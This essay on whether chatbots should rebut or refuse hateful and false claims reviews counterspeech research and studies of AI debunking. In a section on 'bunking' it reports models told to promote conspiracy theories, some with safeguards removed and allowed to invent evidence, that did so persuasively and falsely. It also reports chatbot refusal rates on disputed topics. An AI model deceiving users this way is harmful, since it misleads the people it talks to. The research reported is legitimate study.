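Market power also supports the argument from scale. American law sometimes requires the owner of an important channel to open it to others. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court let a state require a shopping center to admit students with pamphlets and petitions. The Court also let Congress require cable companies to carry local television stations, though according to *Moody* the purpose was to keep those stations in business, not to balance opinions. Justice Clarence Thomas has suggested that courts consider treating platforms like common carriers, which are businesses, such as telephone companies, that must serve everybody.

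None of these precedents covers writing the leaflet. The shopping center didn't have to write the students' pamphlets, and a telephone company carries a caller's words without composing them. Market power gives governments a reason to keep the industry competitive and gives a dominant developer a reason to hesitate before refusing a whole subject, but it doesn't entitle anyone to have a company write for them.

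International human-rights standards offer the most useful way to apply limits on government to companies, because they include one written for companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not legally binding. They call on companies to avoid harming people's rights, to look for possible harm in advance, and to give those affected a way to complain. These rights include those in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 of that treaty protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A government may restrict this freedom only through law, for a listed purpose such as protecting other people's rights, and only where necessary. Article 20 requires governments to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility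 or violence. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation to Article 20, because the ban could conflict with American free-speech law.

Article 19's test was written for governments, but a company can adapt it. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, recommended that online platforms base their content rules on human-rights law. For a chatbot developer, this would mean publishing a clear rule, naming the harm it prevents, and choosing the mildest response that would prevent that harm.

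The obvious objection is that a company, unlike a legislature, is not elected. No independent court reviews its refusals, and words like "necessary" leave it a great deal of discretion. Two developers could apply the test honestly and disagree about Pegida's poster. That is tolerable as long as users can choose between them. Under the Guiding Principles, each company should at least hear complaints. A company also has its own freedom of expression, but the principles concern how it should use that freedom, so they are compatible with *Moody*.

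The test also leads to different results for different requests, which neither a general duty to engage nor a general license to refuse would do. Refusing to explain denial to a student (B) restricts his freedom to seek information and protects nobody. The rights of the people the leaflet attacks can justify refusing to write it (C), and perhaps so can Article 20 if the text amounts to incitement. Even then, the developer should withhold only the leaflet and let the model discuss the history. Refusing to answer the man who calls the Holocaust an invention (A) is hard to justify if a milder response would do more good. A developer that applies this test therefore has to find out whether rebuttal works.

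## Evidence on answering hateful and false speech in public

Whether rebuttal works in public depends on four factual claims that the counterspeech doctrine takes for granted:

1. Answers reach the audience that heard the original speech.
2. They arrive before the harm happens.
3. Listeners weigh them on their merits.
4. Answering a claim doesn't strengthen it.

Researchers have tested versions of all four, mostly on social media, but they don't all define success the same way. A reply could change what the hater does or believes, what bystanders think, or how the target feels. Most experiments measure only what the hater posts afterward, because posts are easy to count.

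### Doubts about the marketplace of ideas

Stanley Ingber (1984), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, disputed the claim that listeners weigh answers on their merits. He argued that people learn early in life which ideas sound reasonable, so the market favors established views, and that unequal access to the mass media adds to their advantage. If he is right, a minority answering a prejudice that most of its neighbors share has a much harder task than a historian answering a Holocaust denier in a country whose schools teach the Holocaust.

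Frederick Schauer (2010) attacked the same claim in *Facts and the First Amendment*. He pointed out that whether people accept a statement depends not only on its truth but also on who said it, how often they have heard it and how well it fits what they already think. A supporter of the doctrine can accept this and still oppose censorship, since officials have the same weaknesses, but she can't assume that people will usually end up believing the true side.

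Philip Napoli argued in *What If More Speech Is No Longer the Solution?* (2018) that social media let liars target the people most likely to believe them, while automated feeds make those people less likely to see a reply. False stories can also spread before anyone has checked them. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) supports his point about who sees replies. The study combined surveys with records of Americans' web browsing and found that people who read a false article almost never read a fact-check of it. It also found that dubious sites made up a small share of most people's reading, so the audience that fact-checkers missed was smaller than Napoli's argument might suggest.

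### Rebuking people who post hate

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested whether the effect of a reply depends on who appears to send it. He found 242 white men who had directed a racist slur at another Twitter user and replied to about four-fifths of them from accounts he controlled. Every reply reminded the man that such language hurts real people. The accounts had a cartoon portrait of either a white man or a Black man, and either more than 500 followers or almost none.

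Only replies from white accounts with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. Munger estimates that the 50 men who received them used it 186 fewer times over the next month. The effect faded from 0.26 fewer uses per man per day in the first week to 0.11 over the month, and Munger could no longer detect it after two months. Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, no kind of reply helped, and those who heard from a Black account with few followers used the slur more. Every reply had the same wording, so the men were responding to who sent it rather than to its merits.

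In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) kept the speaker the same and varied the message. They followed 1,350 Twitter users for four weeks after each had posted a xenophobic or racist tweet. Some users received an appeal to empathy, such as a reminder that the language hurts African Americans. Others received a warning that friends and family could see the tweet, or a picture of an animal with a caption asking them to stop tweeting. A control group received nothing.

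Users who got the appeal to empathy sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet. Warnings and humor had no consistent effect. Measuring six outcomes raises the chance of finding an effect by luck, and after Hangartner and colleagues adjusted for this, neither empathy result was statistically significant by the usual standard, though the one for deletion came very close. The empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets of all kinds, so some users may simply have spent less time on Twitter.

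Several of the same researchers then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025). They divided the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets among several kinds of reply and a control group. Three kinds of reply encouraged senders to see things from the minority's side, for instance by recalling a time when someone had attacked them online. These replies raised the share of senders who deleted the tweet from 5.1% to 8.7%, an effect that remained statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. Simple disapproval had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Over the next four weeks, none of the replies significantly reduced the share of the senders' tweets that were xenophobic.

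A single reply from a stranger can persuade a few people to take back a post, but it is much less certain to change how they behave a month later.

### Replies written by AI

The researchers in these experiments used prepared messages. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested whether replies written by a language model for each post work better. In June and July 2024 they chose X users who had posted hateful content, and 2,664 remained in the final analysis. Some received a stock message, and others received a reply to their post written by Meta's Llama 3 70B, released that April. Both kinds of reply either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. All the replies came from human-controlled accounts with ordinary names, and the researchers tracked the users for two weeks.

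The stock warning worked best. Users who received it wrote an average of 8.0 hateful posts, compared with 9.1 in the control group, which received no reply. The AI-written warning had no detectable benefit. The AI-written appeal to empathy may have done harm, since only 3.7% of users who received it deleted their original post, compared with 7.1% of the control group. Those recipients' later posts also became more toxic than those of users who received a stock appeal, although neither group differed clearly from the control group in toxicity.

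These results don't justify a firm conclusion that AI replies backfire. Bär and colleagues compared four kinds of reply with silence on three outcomes, and only two of the comparisons gave a clear result, one good and one bad. With twelve comparisons, chance could easily account for one of them. Their results also reverse those of Hangartner and colleagues, who found that empathy worked and warnings didn't. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile in the meantime, and that users may have recognized the AI's style and resented it.

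Newer models might not solve the problem, even though they write far better than Llama 3, which is now more than two and a half years old. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4, a stronger model at the time, and saw no difference in reply quality. Better prose would not help much if users mainly disliked hearing from a stranger who wanted to improve them.

More recent work doesn't settle the question either. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested an even older model, LLaMA 2 13B from 2023. The model answered toxic comments from political forums on Reddit in 36 setups, which varied its training and the information it had about the conversation and the commenter. Some replies were more persuasive when the model had seen both the conversation and the commenter's earlier posts, but several other kinds of tailoring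 made the replies worse. The judges were onlookers recruited online, and the replies that impressed them might still annoy the commenters. Neither experiment can show how a 2026 model would do in a public argument.

### Whether haters change their minds

People can delete a tweet out of embarrassment or worry about their jobs, without thinking any better of those they insulted. The senders who replied to Gennaro and colleagues' messages seldom sounded persuaded. Of their 418 replies, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the original hostility or attacked the account that had written to them, and 225 were neutral.

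*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) gives a similar warning that counterspeech could reduce hate speech without changing the beliefs behind it. It bases this on research in which online encounters between political opponents either had no effect on their views or pushed them further apart.

*Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) offers somewhat more encouraging evidence from Reddit. It examined 5,723 exchanges in which somebody challenged a hateful comment and the conversation continued. The original commenter returned without hate in 47% of cases, returned with more hate in 20% and stayed away in 33%. But people who write hateful comments also write ordinary ones, and without a comparison group of unchallenged commenters, the study can't show how many would have returned without hate anyway. Civil returns were more common after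 respectful challenges, and hateful returns were more common after aggressive ones. This may be partly because the nastiest commenters provoke the angriest replies.

### Bystanders

Public counterspeech may have more effect on the people who are watching. In Gennaro and colleagues' experiment, xenophobic tweets that drew an appeal to take the minority's perspective later received an average of 0.9 likes, compared with 2.0 in the control group. The researchers counted deleted tweets as receiving no likes, so some of the difference reflects senders' deletions rather than bystanders' opinions. The difference was also not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple tests.

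Bystanders' comments also affect the tone of a discussion. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* covers more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015, when the arrival of many refugees had made migration the country's most heated subject. The least hate followed when people stated a plain opinion without insults, even if they cited no facts. The study was observational, so calmer discussions may also have attracted calmer people. Still, it suggests that ordinary users can help without being experts.

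Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, tried to influence people before they posted anything. They studied 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hate. For 20 weeks, the researchers paid X to show half of them short videos in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance. Hateful posts and reposts fell by 2.5% in that half, or by an estimated 5.5% among the people who received the ads. About three-quarters of the effect lasted for the next four months, much longer than the effect of Munger's rebukes.

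The videos may have reduced hate partly by reducing posting overall, which fell by 4.6%. They also had no clear effect on the half of users who were more hateful before the experiment. But hateful accounts lost some of their audience. For each additional percentage point of an account's regular reposters who were assigned to see the videos, its regular reposters in the experiment reposted its hate 2.9% less. Jahani and colleagues may therefore have found a way to limit the reach of the worst offenders without persuading them. The celebrities were not answering particular posts, though, so the experiment is better evidence for public campaigns than for rebuttal.

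### Targets

Experiments that count slurs can't show whether the people under attack feel any safer. In Munger's experiment, only the man who sent the tweet and people who clicked on it could see the reply, so some targets probably never knew anyone had defended them. Chung and colleagues note that counterspeech has made targets and bystanders feel more empowered in some studies but has backfired and encouraged more hate in others.

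People outside a targeted group are also unreliable judges of what helps it. In *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) asked members of targeted groups and outsiders to rate AI-written replies to hate speech, and the two sets of ratings differed. The difference shrank but did not disappear when the model used human-rights documents from the UN and the EU.

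*Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 computer-science publications on counterspeech and found that they seldom involved the communities affected by hate speech. In 26 of them, the researchers or other academics labeled or judged the replies. Waldron's question, whether a public answer restores a person's confidence that her neighbors accept her, remains largely untested.

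### Correcting false claims

People use rebukes to urge others to behave better and corrections to tell them that something isn't true. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people a news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and gave some of them a correction as well. Their 2010 article *When Corrections Fail* reported that conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. This became known as the *backfire effect*, and for several years many researchers and journalists believed that corrections often made things worse.

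Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for backfire on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), which describes five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, many of them highly partisan. Participants read a politician's misleading claim, some also read a correction, and all then answered a question about the facts. None of the corrections backfired. People generally moved toward the evidence, even when the correction reflected badly on their own party. Nyhan (2021) has since agreed, in *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, that backfire is rare. He thinks false beliefs survive because the benefit of a correction wears off and people hear the falsehood again from politicians and media they trust.

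Correcting a false belief may also not change the attitude behind it. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2020), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, corrected claims Donald Trump made about crime and unemployment in 2016. His supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him as much as before. A Holocaust denier might similarly concede a point about one document and still hate Jews.

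Repetition makes false claims seem more accurate, which works against corrections. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students gave higher ratings to statements they had seen before, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) reported the effect for invented headlines after a single exposure, even when the headlines were labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. The effect did not occur for plainly absurd claims, such as that the Earth is a perfect square.

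Lepoutre's advice to state the truth in positive terms, without repeating the falsehood, relies on this effect. Experiments on corrections only partly support it. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017), in *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation*, found that a retraction worked better when it restated the false claim, probably because readers then knew what to stop believing. His advice makes more sense for an audience that has never heard the claim. A reply on social media can also bring a post to new people's attention, and for that reason Gennaro and colleagues didn't test neutral replies.

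### How quickly corrections arrive

The experts in the California deepfake case disagreed about whether corrections can keep up with false posts. Research on Community Notes partly supports both sides. Volunteers on X propose a note under a misleading post, and X displays it only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. That rule guards against partisan notes, but meeting it takes time.

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and Saveski (2025) studied about 40,000 posts and estimated what would have happened to each without a note by tracking similar posts that didn't have one. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only about 12% and likes by about 13%, because most of the sharing had already happened. Views fell by only about 5%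 over the same period.

Chuai and colleagues (2024) studied the system's overall effect in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* They found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced it, and they too suspected that the notes came too late. The two studies are compatible because a note has a large effect on sharing once it is visible, but many misleading posts never get one, and most of the others have already spread by the time it appears.

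### Public replies and private chats

Public counterspeech fails most often because many people who see a falsehood never see the answer, and those who do often see it late. Corrections generally do not strengthen ordinary readers' belief in a falsehood. There is more reason to worry about rebuking people who have just posted hate, because some of Munger's subjects got worse after a rebuke and some of Bär's may have too. Evidence does influence listeners, but so do the speaker's standing and the familiarity of the claim.

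When the man who calls the Holocaust an invention (A) types his claim into a chatbot, it can answer him at once, but the field experiments can't show whether the answer would persuade him. Munger's most effective accounts seemed to belong to popular members of the same group as the men they replied to, while a chatbot has no followers and belongs to no group. A private chat also has no bystanders to put pressure on him by withholding likes, though their absence may make it easier for him to admit a mistake.

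The apparent failure of Bär's AI replies doesn't carry over to chatbots either, because those users received one uninvited message from a stranger, whereas a chatbot user has started the conversation and can ask about whatever they doubt. Bär and colleagues also distinguish between a single reply and a long discussion.

Experiments on corrections are a better guide because their participants, like the user, read a text alone. For the user who asks what deniers argue (B), the results support putting the evidence next to each claim, since listing only the claims would make them more familiar without making them less believable. The results also suggest that the effect of a single correction will fade, especially if the user returns to a forum where he hears the claims every day.

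The evidence on public corrections applies directly to the leaflet (C), because an answer would have to reach the leaflet's readers in time, and public corrections most often fail by arriving too late. It also applies to Grok's replies on X, where the correction about Auschwitz, like a late Community Note, could miss people who had already seen the false claim.

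## Evidence on rebuttal in private conversations with AI

In a private chat, a rebuttal always reaches the person who made the claim, so its success depends on whether that person believes it. Many psychologists expected conspiracy theorists not to believe rebuttals, because they thought conspiracy theories met emotional needs that evidence could not address.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that people who believe conspiracy theories had never heard good evidence against the particular reasons that convinced them. They asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory in their own words and list their evidence for it. A language model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with some participants, while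 a comparison group chatted with it about something unrelated. Afterward, everyone rated their statement again.

Talking with an AI reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), and the effect was still there two months later. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, and about one participant in four gave up the theory. A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on the belief scale, so the typical participant became less sure but still believed. The effect was weaker among people who called the theory central to their worldview.

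### Conspiracy theories about Jews

The most popular theory in those experiments was about John F. Kennedy's assassination, which few people today take personally. Antisemitic theories are centuries old and often accompany a dislike of Jews, so evidence might be less effective against them. Nathaniel Rabb and colleagues, including the three researchers behind the 2024 experiments, tested this in January 2025 in the study the ADL published.

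Researchers asked 2,432 American adults about six antisemitic conspiracy theories, and 1,224 rated at least one above the midpoint of the scale. More than one in ten gave that rating to the statement that the historical evidence for the Holocaust is "unreliable or exaggerated".

The researchers randomly divided the 1,224 believers into three groups. The first group discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to make the strongest case it could and to focus on facts instead of scolding. The second group chatted with Claude about working from home. The third group had the same chat, then read a message saying that an AI had evaluated their belief and found it to be a conspiracy theory, and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

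Belief was 13.1 points lower after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated chat, and 9.3 points lower than after the bare statement. The same pattern appeared for each of the six theories, including the one about the Holocaust. The effect was about as large as in the 2024 experiments, so the age of these theories and their ties to prejudice did not make belief in them much harder to reduce.

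About a month later, 896 of the participants answered the questions again, and the researchers estimate that 49% of the original effect remained. But average belief in the debunking group, which had dropped from 82.3 to 67.4, rose only to 70.3. The gap between the groups narrowed mostly because people who had never discussed their theory also became less sure of it.

Correcting a belief doesn't always change the feelings behind it, as the corrections of Donald Trump's claims showed. The ADL study found no significant average change in how favorably participants viewed Jews, but many had viewed Jews favorably from the start. Among the 266 who had not, the debunking conversation raised favorability by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the unrelated chat. A direct comparison of the groups a month later found no significant difference, so it is less certain that this gain lasted.

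The conversation also lowered belief less among participants who endorsed antisemitic theories most strongly and among those who liked Jews least. Advocates of engagement would most like to reach these people.

### A verdict without evidence

In this research, the bare statement comes closest to a refusal that gives a reason. Like most refusals today, it offered a verdict without evidence. The two comparisons together imply that it lowered belief by about 4 points, less than a third of the drop from the debunking conversation.

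But the participants who read the statement had not asked for anything, so they had not been refused. Someone who is refused a leaflet may be annoyed, which could make him less willing to listen. The statement was also a judgment of the participant's belief, whereas a refusal is usually a judgment of the request. Participants could not reply to the statement, while a chatbot user can ask why the model refused and may then get the evidence.

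Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature of a debunking conversation at a time to find out which ones mattered. In one version, they told GPT-4 to persuade participants without using evidence or reasoning. It still told participants that their conspiracy theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 points in the ordinary debunking conversation. Some of the 3.8-point fall may not have been due to the attempt at persuasion, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in a group that only had an unrelated chat.

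This version is less like a refusal because the model tried to change the participant's mind over several turns, but more like one because the disagreement came from the chatbot the participant was talking to. Both tests suggest that a model that tells believers they are wrong without giving evidence will change their beliefs only slightly.

### Informing instead of persuading

In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to persuade, while OpenAI tells its models by default not to try to change users' minds. If rebuttal worked only when a model tried to persuade, OpenAI's rule would remove most of the benefit.

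*Just the Facts* suggests that AI rebuttals don't depend mainly on persuasive technique. When Costello and colleagues told the model to inform participants with relevant facts and counterarguments rather than persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points. The model still gave evidence but dropped much of its friendly talk. The experiment also found no clear loss of effect when replies were about half the usual length, or when participants were warned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. However, it could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, so persuasive technique may still add a little.

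In the second experiment, some participants received a single message from GPT-5.2 that responded to the reasons they had given, and they could not reply. The researchers estimate that this message achieved 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. A model can therefore achieve much of the effect in its first answer, provided that the user has explained why he holds the belief. If he types only that the Holocaust is an invention (A), the model would have to ask for his reasons or answer the most common arguments, which may not include his.

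### Events that are still unfolding

Models are trained on a great deal of the enormous historical record on the Holocaust, but they have much less information for assessing a rumor about last week's shooting. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, each within days of a political shooting, for *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They questioned 472 believers in conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump, and 1,042 believers in theories about the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist.

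Some participants discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini, some had an unrelated chat, and some read a list of 15 checked facts about the event. In both experiments, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated chat. It lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list of facts did for the Trump shooting, and by 6.5 points more for the Kirk shooting. Everyone in the list group read the same facts, so the list could not address a participant's own suspicions.

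After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, Gemini relied less on facts and more on urging patience and careful use of sources. A rebuttal can apparently help even before the facts are known, by showing that an unanswered question does not prove a plot. Brandeis's condition that there be time for discussion is easier to meet when people can start discussing an event within the same week.

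The researchers also checked whether participants' new skepticism extended to later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman was waiting for him. Participants who had taken part in the debunking conversation were less likely to think the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, a similar check on a shooting at a Michigan church found no such effect.

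The models can also be unreliable on recent events. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, Gemini wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered.

### When the model argues for the theory

The counterspeech doctrine assumes that a true answer has some advantage over a false claim. Arguing against a conspiracy theory is *debunking*, and researchers call arguing for one *bunking*. If a chatbot can do both equally well, its success at debunking shows that it is persuasive, but doesn't show that being true gave its argument an advantage.

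In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, except in the study that required true claims. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

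| Model | Fall after debunking | Rise after bunking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Standard GPT-4o was almost equally persuasive whether it argued for the theory ("bunking") or against it. Its safeguards rarely stopped it from bunking, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of those conversations. Participants also liked the bunking model better. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative and found it more cooperative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

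In the study of GPT-4o without safeguards, debunking had one advantage over bunking, or arguing for a theory. It moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while bunking moved only 7% that far. Bunking persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to drop theirs almost entirely.

Telling the model to use only true claims cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the model no longer tried to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it once it began presenting accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than standard GPT-4o.

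Belief still rose by 4.6 points, although only about 6% of the checkable claims supporting the theory were false. The model picked out suspicious-looking facts and left out the context that explained them. A model could support Holocaust denial the same way, by quoting genuine documents selectively. Developers therefore need to consider what conclusion the whole answer supports, as well as checking individual sentences.

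Costello and colleagues put their instructions where a business customer would put its own. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released after GPT-4o, mostly disregarded instructions to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. As a result, belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed the instructions, and between 41% and 89% of their checkable claims for the theories were false. OpenAI's result shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions.

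### Correcting the damage

For ethical reasons, the researchers told everyone in the bunking groups that the AI might have misled them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. In the study of the model without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. After bunking by standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

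This strongly supports counterspeech under nearly ideal conditions. The correction came minutes after the falsehoods, from a model with access to the whole earlier conversation, and participants already knew they had probably been deceived. Someone misled by a chatbot at home has none of these advantages.

In the last of the four studies, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. Bunking had much less influence on posts. With Claude and Grok, for example, the proportion who would share a supportive post rose by about 9 points, which could have been due to chance. The difference between debunking and bunking appeared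 even among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the model argued for. The researchers suspect that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they think privately.

That is encouraging for request C, since a man who discusses denial with a model before posting a leaflet might decide not to post it. But the result may not apply to him, because these participants were undecided about their theories and he has presumably made up his mind.

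### Political persuasion

Experiments on ordinary politics also found that AI models persuade mostly through evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving it information about the user added less than one percentage point, so OpenAI loses little persuasive power by forbidding its models to tailor political arguments to a user's family circumstances.

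The models that made the most factual claims also got more of them wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A developer that rewards its model for changing minds may therefore unintentionally get more falsehoods. A few invented details in an answer to a Holocaust denier would give him a good reason to reject the rest.

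Effects on political opinions also fade. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of its effect remained. In these experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The single message in *Just the Facts* came closer to matching the effect of a full conversation, possibly because it answered the participant's own reasons.

Another group of researchers tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of the work, the chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on existing supporters. The researchers had told the models to rely on facts, but those campaigning for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Scientific American reported that the chatbots were less persuasive when they didn't support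 their arguments with evidence.

AI models can now be more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

### Distrust of the chatbot

How well rebuttal works depends partly on what the user thinks of the model. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Belief fell by about 7 points among those who knew it was an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which seems to explain much of the difference. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in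 *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had earlier found no meaningful difference between people who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to a human expert. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI since then, or that they are warier of it on health.

Political attacks on AI companies could deepen this distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model's training data favored the other party's sources, next to a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's leaders. The correction still worked, but the warning made it 28% less effective. People who had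 read the warning also argued back more and were less willing to use AI this way again.

A man who thinks that Jews control the technology companies already suspects the AI's aims, and he may take its evidence as further proof of the plot. The ADL study also raises this danger and suggests telling users what the model is trying to do and what instructions it has. Doing so seems unlikely to make the model much less persuasive, since participants in *Just the Facts* who were warned about the AI's aim changed their minds about as much as the others.

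### From paid volunteers to ordinary users

Nearly all of these participants came from companies that supply people for online surveys. They had agreed to spend time on a task, which the most committed believers may never do. The participants in *Just the Facts* joined without knowing that the subject was conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. More people quit the experiment on the Trump shooting. Thirty-two left after being assigned to the debunking conversation, compared with three assigned to the unrelated chat and none assigned to the list of facts. The researchers still found an effect when they counted those who quit as unchanged, but some believers will quit a debunking conversation even in a paid study.

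The experiments also mainly measured what people said they believed. Participants might have lowered their ratings to please the researchers, but those who read the bare statement also knew what the researchers thought of their belief, and their ratings hardly changed. The effects also lasted, which makes politeness a poor explanation. Unlike the studies of hateful tweets, none of these experiments tracked what people posted afterward.

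One group of collaborators produced most of the research on conspiracy theories, so the results from Ballot and colleagues and from DiGiuseppe and Robison are valuable outside confirmation. Both teams found that chatbots can correct beliefs, within limits that depend on who the user thinks is speaking.

The models in these experiments had instructions to address the false belief, and they usually received a summary of the participant's reasons for it. Commercial chatbots often have neither, so the results show what rebuttal can achieve when it happens. Finding out how often it happens requires audits of ordinary chatbots.

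Believers may not look for a conversation with a debunking chatbot. The ADL study calls this a central challenge and suggests building such chatbots into search engines and social media, or advertising them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will keep up long, demanding political discussions outside a survey, although their own participants averaged seven turns and needed only two to be paid.

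The man who tells a chatbot that the Holocaust is an invention (A) has already started the conversation, so nobody has to seek him out to rebut him. The user who asks what deniers argue (B) wants the information and is likely to read the answer. The man who wants a denial leaflet (C) may leave as soon as the model declines to write it, so the first reply may be the only one he reads. Any evidence meant to change his mind would have to appear in that reply, alongside the refusal. *Just the Facts* suggests that a single message could work, but its readers had explained their beliefs and had not just had a request refused.

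## How often chatbots rebut, refuse or repeat falsehoods

Three organizations have tested how commercial chatbots respond to false, hateful or disputed claims when not instructed to rebut them, and each used its own standard for a good answer.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, wants a model to supply the arguments a user asks for. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, wants it to debunk false claims in the news. The ADL wants it to counter antisemitism and extremism. If a user asks for talking points in support of an article that denies the Holocaust, and the model declines and explains why, the ADL would reward the reply but the think tank would count it as a refusal. A one-line refusal to answer a question about a false news story would fail the think tank's test because the user didn't get the material he wanted, and NewsGuard's because the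 model didn't rebut the falsehood.

### Refusals on disputed subjects

In January 2024 Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama sent each chatbot 28 prompts. Ten asked for the arguments behind a disputed view, and 18 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The five chatbots with usable results supplied the arguments 94% of the time but wrote only 39% of the posts. They refused 41% of all prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2 supplied every argument and wrote none of the posts. Three of the five would write a post saying that COVID-19 had not leaked from a Chinese laboratory, but not one saying that it had.

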